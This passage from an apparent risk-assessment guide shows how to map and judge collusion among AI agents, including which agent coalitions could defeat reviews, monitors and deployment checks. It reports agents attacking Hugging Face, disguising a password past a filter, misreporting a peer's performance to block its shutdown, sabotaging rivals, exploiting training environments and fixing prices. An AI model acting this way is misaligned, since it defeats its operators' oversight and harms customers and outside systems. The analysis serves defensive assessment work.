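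| Control | Purpose | Agents that must not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer tests and approves every change | Keep flaws out of the product | A coder and the reviewer |
| Two coders write payment code separately and a program compares the results | Catch wrong charges | The two coders |
| An engineer signs off on tasks the planner labels sensitive | Let a person see risky changes | The planner and a coder |
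| The deployment agent checks that code has not changed since approval | Keep out unreviewed code | A coder and the deployment agent |
| The monitor reads the logs and alerts an engineer | Catch forbidden actions | The monitor and any agent it watches |
| A network filter limits the coders to approved sites | Protect outside systems | None |

The network filter is different because ordinary software enforces it, so it doesn't depend on whether the agents cooperate. The company could do the same for the deployment check by having a program compare the approved code with the released code. It would then have to protect the program from the agents, but it would no longer rely on the deployment agent to run the check.

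The engineer's sign-off depends on two agents, even though a human gives it. The engineer sees only the tasks that the planner labels sensitive, so even a diligent engineer may never see a risky task that the planner labels routine.

Comparing two coders' work can fail even if the coders have no contact. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is correlated failure, and the assessor should record it separately because cutting off every channel between the coders would not fix it.

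### From 247 coalitions to six

Eight agents make 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2), but a coalition can also be larger than a pair. Each agent is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible groups. Subtracting the empty group and the eight groups of one leaves 247 possible coalitions. If the coders' helpers brought the team to 16 agents, there would be 120 pairs and 65,519 coalitions, too many for anyone to examine one by one.

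Many of the 247 coalitions pose the same threat. The four coders have the same job and powers, so pairing the first coder with the reviewer is no different from pairing the third coder with the reviewer. Counting by role reduces the number of coalitions to 74.

The assessor can then identify which coalitions could defeat a control, leaving out any that include an unnecessary member. For example, if a coder and the reviewer could get a flawed change approved without the planner, the assessor would list only those two. If one agent could defeat the control alone, that is a fault in the agent and belongs in the threat model whether or not agents collude.

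When several controls guard against the same harm, the number of agents that must collude to cause it depends on what each control checks. In the two-agent example, the reviewer stopped running its security test. Suppose the new monitor raises an alert if the test hasn't run. The reviewer could still run the test and approve the change regardless of the result, so the coder and the reviewer would not need the monitor's help. If the monitor also repeated some of the tests itself, they would need it to collude with them.

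A coder and the deployment agent would need the monitor's cooperation, because the missing comparison would show up in the deployment agent's log. This three-agent coalition can come off the list, since the deployment agent and the monitor could do at least as much harm without the coder.

Five small coalitions remain: a coder and the reviewer, two coders, the planner and a coder, a coder and the monitor, and the deployment agent and the monitor. Experiments suggest that agents in powerful roles matter most, which is a reason to start with the coalitions that include the reviewer, the monitor or the deployment agent.

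Looking for the smallest coalition works well when a group needs certain permissions, but less well when its advantage comes from its size. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were numerous, but none of them held a special position. The network filter in the example does not depend on separation, but four coders sharing what they learn may find a gap in it that one would miss, so it makes sense to add all four coders as a sixth entry. A company with hundreds of identical agents should treat that entry as one of its main concerns.

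### Writing a threat statement

Each entry now needs a sentence specific enough for somebody to check, such as "The coding agent and the review agent could use comments in the code to get a deliberate flaw past the review, which would expose customers' payment details." "Agents may collude to bypass security controls" is too general, because it is true of almost any system with more than one agent and there is no obvious way to test or fix it.

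The precise statement names the coalition, the channel, the control and the harm. It tells a tester which two agents to run together and an engineer that the company needs to keep the comments. An assessor can also show that the statement is wrong. If a program removes all comments before the reviewer sees the code, this route does not exist, and the assessor can delete the entry or look for another channel. A statement that leaves out the harm may still be testable, but the company cannot decide how much effort it deserves.

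The same four parts give the following list for the whole team.

| Coalition | Channel | Control defeated | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coder and the reviewer | Comments in the code | Review | A deliberate flaw exposes payment details |
| Two coders | Build cache | Comparison of separate versions | Customers pay the wrong amount |
| The planner and a coder | Task descriptions | Engineer's sign-off | A risky change to customers' records goes live unseen |
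| A coder and the monitor | The coder's log | Monitoring | Company code appears on a public site |
| The deployment agent and the monitor | The deployment agent's log | Monitoring | Customers' records leave the live system |
| All four coders | Build cache | Network filter | The agents attack another company |

None of these entries gives a motive or a probability. The assessor can only estimate the probabilities after looking at motives and test results.

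An entry may have no channel, as when near-copies of a model cooperate without communicating. The assessor should then write "none needed" rather than invent a channel, because listing one would suggest that blocking it could help.

### What existing frameworks offer

Several published methods help with this mapping, although most cover collusion only briefly. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, a method published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the marketplace where agents deal with users. The assessor breaks the system into parts, looks for threats within and across the layers, ranks the threats, and plans and monitors the fixes. The first step covers each agent's capabilities, goals and interactions, so it produces much of the inventory needed to map possible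 collusion.

Huang criticises older methods for neglecting collusion, which he describes as agents "secretly coordinating to achieve malicious goals". Yet he does not include collusion among the threats he lists for the seven layers, for the connections between layers, or for eight common designs. For the multi-agent design, he lists an attacker who interferes with messages and one who impersonates an agent. Both threats begin with an intruder, but the coder and the reviewer could defeat the company's review without one, and they would not need to do it secretly.

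OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) two months after MAESTRO. The guide applies an existing OWASP list of agent threats to systems with several agents. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, part of a community playbook based on the guide, reproduces the 15 core threats, which include rogue agents and corrupted communication but not collusion.

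The guide seems to go somewhat further than this list. According to hackernoobtips' summary, *Navigating the Labyrinth*, it mentions malicious agents that cooperate, and collusion that emerges unexpectedly, even through a shared server. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt judged its coverage partial. They say the guide warns about agents losing trust in one another but does not deal with agents that approve each other's work to get better scores. They found no coverage of covert coordination.

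Their own additions are closer to what the example company needs. One is a verifier that always accepts another agent's output to keep the task completion rate high, which is almost the same as the case of the coder and the reviewer. Each entry has a description, a route and an example, but the assessor still has to add which control fails in their own system and what harm follows.

MAESTRO's community playbook turns the method into ten phases, including an inventory of components, a map of trust boundaries and a review of the risk left after the fixes. MAESTRO's *Overview* counts tool calls, agents' messages and shared memory as channels, as an assessor of collusion would, but it focuses on outsiders who intercept or alter the traffic. Encrypting the messages would help against outsiders but wouldn't prevent collusion between two agents that both have permission to read them.

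*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, describes six ways in which agents inside one organisation can fail together. None is called collusion, but the closest is "mixed motive dynamics", in which each agent pursues a sensible goal of its own and the overall result is poor. The paper leaves out adversarial settings and focuses more on unreliable models than deceptive ones, on the grounds that most risks to organisations at the time came from models that were not capable enough. That choice was defensible in July 2025, but a year later OpenAI's agents were capable enough to break into another company's servers.

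The institute's August 2026 report is broader. It sorts systems into three levels by who governs them: one organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or nobody in particular. It is the best of these sources for finding channels because it counts a shared file system as a link between agents. In its main catalogue for a single organisation, however, the failures between agents are misunderstandings and the spread of errors, false beliefs or private data. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, introduces collusion at the second of these levels, where agents work for organisations with different interests. Its main example is two companies' agents that match each other's price rises without exchanging a message.

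That is a natural place for price collusion, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, and all eight agents in the example belong to one company. Both groups had a reason to cooperate even though their agents shared an owner. Reid and colleagues could not have used the accounts from OpenAI and METR, which were published 16 days after the report. A company that runs all its own agents should still read the material on collusion between organisations.

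For the company in the example, MAESTRO and the OWASP guide would be most useful for the inventory and for attacks from outside, and the 2026 Gradient report for the channels. Neither MAESTRO's six steps nor the playbook's ten phases include a separate step for identifying which agents must not cooperate if a control is to work. The assessor can add this step once the list of controls is complete.

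## Judging whether agents with a common goal will help one another

The assessor next asks which agents on the example company's threat list would have a motive to help one another. A motive here is anything in an agent's training, task or instructions that makes it likely to cooperate, so it doesn't require feelings or loyalty. All eight agents work for one company, and agents with one operator often have the same model, grader and obstacles. These can give them a common cause that the operator never intended.

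### The same model and similar tasks

Agents that run on the same model tend to have the same ideas. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. METR also noticed that many messages on the message board seemed too terse for a reader without background to follow, yet other agents appeared to understand them immediately, perhaps because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

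Copies of the same model can find and understand each other more easily, but this does not make them cooperate. Anthropic had agents that could talk to each other play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

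Similar tasks are a stronger reason to expect agents to help one another when one agent's success doesn't make another's less likely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had hundreds of different programs to break into, but they all believed the same grader would judge them. Anything one agent learned about the grader was just as useful to the others, and that agent lost almost nothing by sharing it.

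An agent that volunteered for a dangerous experiment did risk its own chance of passing. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The group would gain three expected passes (300 × 0.01) and lose 0.02. An agent that counts the others' results would accept, but one that counts only its own would refuse unless it had no chance left. The less an agent has to lose, the less altruism it needs to help. One of METR's volunteers, EARLY[big], still had a very large budget but had already seen its flag, which it thought would disqualify it. It worried about forfeiting its chance, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

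### What training rewards

OpenAI found that single agents in training had picked up habits that could lead to collusion. One agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, although the site had no way to set one. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and also earned a reward. This kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. A model that has learned to look beyond its task for what it needs is more likely to come across other agents and use them as another resource.

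OpenAI also trains its models to work together, using an official tool that lets an agent hand parts of a task to a few helpers. In rare cases during training, agents collaborated through improvised channels when this tool was switched off. Sometimes an agent found a note that another agent had left for itself in shared storage, and inferred that another agent was present. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from training with the official tool, where collaboration helps.

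Anderson suggests in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent that learns from this training to take orders from a coordinator may also take them from a group it happens to meet. That would help explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. If it does, that might explain why its agents also coordinated without permission in AISI's tests.

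OpenAI worked backwards from the incident. Its report does not compare the research model with a version that never had the collaboration tool or never earned rewards for such exploits, so we know the habits came before the attack, but not how much each one contributed. A company that buys its models from a developer cannot see the training, so it has to ask the developer about it or run its own tests.

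### Tasks with no honest solution

Almost all the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved. The same pattern had appeared two months earlier in ordinary training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked the package server to try to reach the internet. It failed, but left a stray file on the server. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left the note that started the first message board.

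In both cases, the agent could not finish its task with what it had, so it searched its surroundings and found a service that other agents also used. Anderson argues that agents stuck on a task are the most likely to look for allies, because an agent that can finish alone has little need for them. Anderson also thinks that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. If so, the agents that found the board were easy to persuade, and a random sample of the same model might have resisted more.

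Still, an assessor can't rule out collusion just because every task has a solution. The agents on the German wiki colluded even though their tasks were possible.

### A manager that will not accept a refusal

An agent may also help because another agent keeps telling it to. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026 by Irregular, a security company that tests AI systems, describes experiments on a fictional company's network with agents built on publicly available models. In one experiment, a user asked who the next chief executive would be, but only administrators could open the document containing the answer. A lead agent passed the request to a sub-agent, which reported that it did not have access.

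The lead agent's instructions told it not to take no for an answer and to have its sub-agents work around obstacles. It ordered the sub-agent to try again and claimed that the board was furious, although neither its instructions nor the request mentioned this. The sub-agent then broke through the document system's access control and delivered the answer. Neither agent's instructions mentioned security.

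A second experiment more closely resembles the coder and the reviewer in the example company. An author agent wrote social media posts, and a reviewer agent checked and published them. A malicious user demanded a post containing a password and falsely claimed that management had approved it. The agents refused in most runs, but in some the author argued that the decision was not theirs to make, and the reviewer gave in. A filter for sensitive data then blocked the post, and in some of these runs the two agents worked together to disguise the password and get it past the filter. The reviewer's instructions were to accept posts without much criticism because the author was exceptional. An operator who wants fast approvals could easily write similar instructions.

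Irregular gives no exact rates and reports no comparison with milder instructions, so we can't tell how much the lead agent's pressure added to the effect of the operator's wording. In another of its experiments, an agent working alone with urgent instructions switched off a security program. But a lead agent does add persistence. A lone agent that refuses can stop there, but a sub-agent that refuses gets another message from a lead agent that has been told not to give up.

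### The reasons the attackers gave

METR's transcripts are the most direct evidence of motive because they include the agents' written reasoning. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour, about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on July 11. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
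| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only three agents had no interest in the grader, so at least 18 of the 21 that wanted to help their peers also hoped to learn about it. When the classifier had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. On these figures, most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for their own tasks.

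Goodwill seems to have played a larger part in the rest of the agents' work. In most cases they shared discoveries without any clear benefit to themselves, and many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". METR did not notice agents free-riding by steering others towards work of general use while concentrating on their own tasks. A few agents did concentrate on their own tasks, and a few made explicit trades, such as two that agreed to look after each other's prepared files in case one crashed. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had used it, because it feared that the others would rush in and prompt someone to fix the weakness. It is hard to separate goodwill from self-interest here because almost any discovery about the grader could later help the agent that shared it. The important point for an operator is that these agents cooperated without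 anyone having to reward them for it.

The classifications are rough. METR did not have time to check them carefully, and its AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. A fair number of mistakes could erase the gap between 25 and 21, but not the one between 97 and 21.

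Few of the agents seem to have been confused about what was allowed. METR looked for such confusion in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task, and METR found none that concluded the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another explained why it would continue anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

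A few agents held back. One saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, described this as malicious activity and did not join in. A second had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, but it kept using stolen login details. The agent that vetoed an email to a researcher also held back.

No agent alerted a person, and METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. Others reported to the message board, as if the group were the proper authority. An operator who hopes that one honest agent will expose a coalition should give the agents a way to report and test whether they use it.

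### When the agents' tasks conflict

Agents running the same model do not always cooperate. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several models, with up to four hours per run.

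All the tested models quickly assumed that the other agents were getting in their way on purpose. The agents locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although some did so only after one agent had won by force.

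Comparing Anthropic's experiment with the Hugging Face attack suggests that compatible goals matter more than a common model. Nearly all the attackers shared a model, as did the three agents in each run of the experiment. But the attackers could all use the same information about the grader, whereas the program in the experiment could end up in only one language.

The experiment is weaker evidence about shared identity, since the agents may not have known they were dealing with copies of themselves. One of them worried that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", which suggests it thought they could be people. A better test would keep the conflicting tasks and vary only what the agents believe about one another. The models and setting also differed from OpenAI's, so the two cases are not a controlled comparison.

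A truce can also be bad for the operator. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to resolve the conflict. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. One agent looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour its own language. Settling the conflict by contest was a small act of collusion if the operator had not allowed the agents to decide such questions themselves.

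Research on shutdown suggests that models sometimes help each other even without a common task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave models work that could lead to another model's shutdown, and told them about their past interactions with it. Some protected the other model without being asked, for instance by misreporting its performance or interfering with the shutdown, and they did so more when it had been cooperative in the past. This could be a sign of loyalty among AI systems, but the models may also have been reluctant to lose a useful colleague or to take part in something they saw as harmful. In the example company, any of these explanations would be a reason not to let one agent decide whether to switch off another that it has worked with for months.

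### Can variety keep capable agents apart?

Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion, even among very capable systems, because each colluder has to expect that the others will go along and that none will reveal the plan. Designers control each system's goals, information and memory, so they can undermine this expectation. They can give the systems different goals and information, keep them from building up a shared history, and have some of them look for faults in the others' work. As more systems of different kinds take part, one of them is more likely to refuse or expose the rest.

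Critics reply that sufficiently capable systems may cooperate anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that such systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code and then act as a single agent. A more modest reply is that agents with different tasks can still share an interest, such as getting past the same check.

The Hugging Face attack supports the modest version. The agents had separate tasks and were supposed to work in isolation, which looks like the variety that Drexler recommends, but they shared the goal of getting past the same grader. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents had conflicting goals, which prevented cooperation at first. The conflict also led to sabotage, so an operator who sets agents against each other may replace one problem with another. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, which suggests that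 conflicting goals may be a weaker barrier to cooperation for newer models.

Dividing information between agents has worked better, at least with some models. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also held separate facts that together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Over 400 trials per model, most models' groups chose correctly only 17 to 36% of the time, because the agents failed to pool what they knew. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time. The task was permitted, so the experiment measures the agents' ability to combine information rather than their willingness to collude. It still suggests that operators can't rely on dividing information for much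 longer.

Limiting agents' shared history helps only if they cannot rebuild it. OpenAI's agents started their runs with no record of one another, but within hours newcomers could find such a record on the board. The shutdown experiments suggest that this record matters, because the models protected cooperative peers more. An operator who clears the agents' memories should therefore also clear the files, caches and outside services where they could have left messages.

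The attack did not test Drexler's proposal, although the lack of informers is the result that looks worst for him. His proposal depends on having different systems, some with the job of finding fault. Almost all the attackers ran on one model, and OpenAI had not assigned any of them to look for misconduct. The attack did not test Yudkowsky's stronger claim either, because the agents coordinated through ordinary messages, not by analysing each other's code.

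Consistent with this evidence, Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models, because copies of a model tend to go wrong together. That would help in the example company if the monitor currently runs on the same model as the coders. It would not help much if the company also judged the monitor by how much work the coders finished, because the monitor and the coders would then both gain from ignoring a problem.

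### Questions to ask about a given system

The assessor can ask the following questions about each coalition on the threat list. Several answers that point towards cooperation are a reason to test that coalition early, but they don't give the probability that its members will cooperate.

- Do the agents run on the same model? Copies tend to have the same ideas, as the 18 agents that chose one name did, and they seem to understand each other's shortest messages.
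- Can one agent benefit from another's success or knowledge without losing anything? The Hugging Face attackers could, and they shared freely. The agents that had to rewrite one program in different languages fought.
- Does the same check stand between several agents and success? Of the 100 agents whose motives METR had classified, 97 wanted to know more about the grader.
- Did the developer reward the model for going outside its task? OpenAI found such rewards in the training behind its research model. If the developer won't say, the operator has to treat the answer as unknown.
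- Did the model learn to collaborate, and does it still do so when the official tool is off? OpenAI saw this happen in rare cases during training.
- Can every agent finish its task within the rules, and does it know what to do if it can't? OpenAI's first message board began with a request for a missing file.
- Can one agent keep pressing another that has refused? In the example company, the planner's instructions should tell it to pass a coder's refusal to an engineer. Irregular's lead agent had the opposite instruction.
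- Does any agent have little left to lose? The volunteers for dangerous experiments were mostly agents that expected to fail or were running out of budget.
- Have the agents built up a record of helping one another? In the shutdown experiments, models were more protective of peers that had cooperated with them.
- Would any agent report the others, and does it have a way to reach a person? METR found no agent that did so, and some of the few that considered it saw no way to.

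## Judging whether rival agents will collude

Unlike agents with a common goal, agents that serve different owners often need a threat of punishment to help one another, because each can gain at the others' expense. Suppose the example company adds a ninth agent to set its product's price every day, and a competitor also uses an agent to set its price. Both companies earn more if both prices stay high, but either can earn still more for a while by undercutting the other. The economic theory of cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to restrain competition, can help an assessor judge which rivals could keep such an agreement going.

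### How a cartel holds together

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms want to collude and asked why they often fail. They first have to agree on terms, which takes more than choosing one price because customers differ in how much they buy and how urgently they need the product. They then have to notice when a member cheats, since a firm that secretly breaks the agreement earns more than one that keeps it. Finally, they have to punish the cheat, which Stigler thought was the easiest step because the other firms can match the lower price as soon as they know about it.

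Noticing a secret discount is harder. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller that offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being found out (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a seller that offers it to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price for many small customers while secretly giving discounts to a few large ones.

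A firm can also suspect cheating when it loses customers, but customers leave for other reasons too. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to a gambler who expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20. That could be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 rounds when he expected to lose 300 would be hard to explain without a loaded die.

Public prices remove most of the doubt about whether a rival has cut its price. Stigler predicted that collusion would work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, since every bidder then learns what the others bid. Online shops publish their prices too, and a pricing agent can check them every few minutes. AI agents may therefore notice a cut in a posted price faster than the firms Stigler studied could, but this advantage doesn't extend to private discounts.

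### How patient the agents must be

The theory of repeated games turns this into a condition that an assessor can calculate. Let D be a firm's profit in the period when it cheats, C its profit while the cartel holds, and N its profit under ordinary competition. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient firms. Assume that every firm charges the cartel price until one cheats, after which they all charge the competitive price permanently.

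A firm that never cheats earns C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A firm that cheats now earns D + δN + δ²N + …, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Cooperation lasts if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

If an agent earns 10 per round in the cartel, 15 in the round when it cheats and 6 per round in the competition that follows, the cartel can last only if the discount factor is at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56. At 0.5, the cartel breaks up because cheating is worth 21 in total and loyalty 20, but at 0.6 it can last because loyalty is worth 25 and cheating 24.

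The calculation assumes that the others notice the cheating after one period. If they take two, the cheat collects 15 twice and the required discount factor rises to √(5/9), or about 0.75. This illustrates Stigler's problem, since members have to be more patient when detection is slower.

| Term | For a firm | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating once (D) | Profit before rivals react | Profit or score before the other agents react |
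| Cartel profit (C) | Profit while all keep the agreement | Result while all the agents cooperate |
| Competitive profit (N) | Profit after a price war | Result after cooperation breaks down |
| Discount factor (δ) | Weight on future profit | Weight that training and instructions put on later results, and the chance that the same agents meet again |

An agent that will never meet its rivals again should cheat, because it has no future profit to lose. But replacing agents often may not prevent collusion, because agents do not always respond to incentives as the formula assumes. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that collusion formed under a reward continued after the reward ended, even when the researchers told the agents it had ended. When one agent was replaced, the remaining agent also kept behaving collusively. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but it often continued when they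 kept part of their memory.

Even when the condition holds, it shows only that a cartel can last. Competing in every period is also stable, however patient the agents are, so the assessor needs evidence of what the agents actually do.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello reported an early experiment in 2020 using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions, records how much reward each one brings in each situation and gradually favours the best. Two such programs competed on price in a simulated market. With enough time to learn, they kept prices above the competitive level, although they could not exchange messages and nobody had told them to collude. When one cut its price, the other responded by lowering its own, and both then gradually raised them again.

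Sceptics doubted that this would happen in practice, because the programs needed long, costly training and competitors could easily exploit them. Language models are already trained, so *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into nearly the same market, each setting prices for one firm.

Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer. A unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92.

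Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In the first they repeated that profit came first, and in the second they pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Under the second version the agents charged 1.69 on average over the last 50 periods, about halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Under the first they charged substantially more and earned close to the monopoly profit. In February 2026, after two years of progress in AI, the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The agents still priced above the competitive level, at 1.79 on average.

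To find out why, they rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered it by a similar amount. Plans to avoid a price war thus explain part of the high prices, though the effect of a single sentence was small.

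A cartel is easy to sustain in this market. According to the researchers' demand equation, a firm can earn about 41 in one period by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price, compared with 33.75 by matching that price and 22.29 under competition. Collusion therefore requires a discount factor of only about 0.39, so finding it here is weak evidence that agents could sustain it where cheating is more profitable.

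### Changing the sellers and the market

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and varied how far ahead they told each agent to look and how much of its rival's past prices it could see.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
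| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory, since a short-sighted agent has more reason to cheat and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a price cut. Mixing in a Q-learning program also kept prices near the competitive level, but mixing two sizes of the same model did not, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Variety therefore helps prevent collusion only if it stops the agents from understanding or monitoring each other.

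In theory, collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers because a cheat can take customers from more rivals. If firms sell identical goods and competition leaves them no profit, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two firms and 0.8 with five. The drop to 3% with five agents fits this theory, but the rise to 36% with three does not. One possible reason is that a third seller lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room to raise prices above it.

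Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour among buyers. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that both valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should have pushed the bids up to the item's full value. Changing one sentence in the instructions removed almost all the collusion. When the sentence stressed that low bids mean higher profits, the agents often bid well below the item's value and earned 11.5% of it on average. When it stressed that high bids win more often, they earned 0.6%.

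*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment on a market where buyers and sellers continuously post offers. The sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Regulatory oversight reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it.

Rivals can divide the market instead of fixing a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had language models run firms that chose how much of several products to make, and the firms divided the products between them. Stigler thought that assigning each customer to one seller was almost as effective as fixing market shares, because a seller who undercuts its rivals then wins little business in the short run. An assessor who looks only for matching prices could miss a divided market, because firms that sell different products have no prices to compare.

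### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

In most of these experiments, the agents see little except prices and sales. Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, is closer to running a business. Several models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They buy stock from suppliers, deal with customers and can email one another. Their instructions are to do whatever it takes to make the most money.

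*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 game in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed under human pseudonyms on a simulated San Francisco street. All three were buying drinks for $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed (Reece, 2026). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Opus accused Sol of manipulation but promised not to report it, then matched the $2.14 price. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty, but management never intervened.

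The agents solved the first two of Stigler's problems easily. They agreed on terms by email, and Opus noticed the cheating within a day. The punishment was mild, since the price of $2.14 was still 64 cents above cost and customers had gained one cent per drink at that point.

By the repeated-game condition, the agreement should have been sustainable. With three equal sellers, the cartel price earns each one 65 cents on a third of the sales. If undercutting by one cent wins every customer, the cheat earns 64 cents on all the sales, nearly three times as much. If competition then removed all profit, a daily discount factor of about 0.66 would be enough to sustain the agreement, and an agent judged on its balance at the end of the year should be far more patient than that. Sol cheated anyway, and the known end date may be one reason. Nobody can punish cheating on the last day, so everyone expects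 it then and has a reason to cheat the day before, and so on back to the start. Sol may also have expected a weak response.

Models differ widely in how often they collude, and newer models don't always collude more often than older ones. The figures below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and its earlier report *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

| Model | Conduct in the Arena | Games |
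|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The only model to start price collusion | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted invitations to collude | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Never accepted | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined a cartel in every game | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected collusion about 30 times | 4 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | Did not collude | 4 |

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is striking, but four to six games are too few to give a reliable rate, and the models faced different rivals. Opus 5.5 also still lied to suppliers, so its refusal to join cartels does not show that it was honest in general.

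A refusal in the test may not carry over to a real market. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 turned down collusion because it expected a penalty, not because it thought collusion was wrong. It accepted in the later games. Models may also recognise the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, in a version of the test without rivals, recalled having read the paper that describes the test. A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it believes no real customer will pay.

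### Collusion, caution or slow learning

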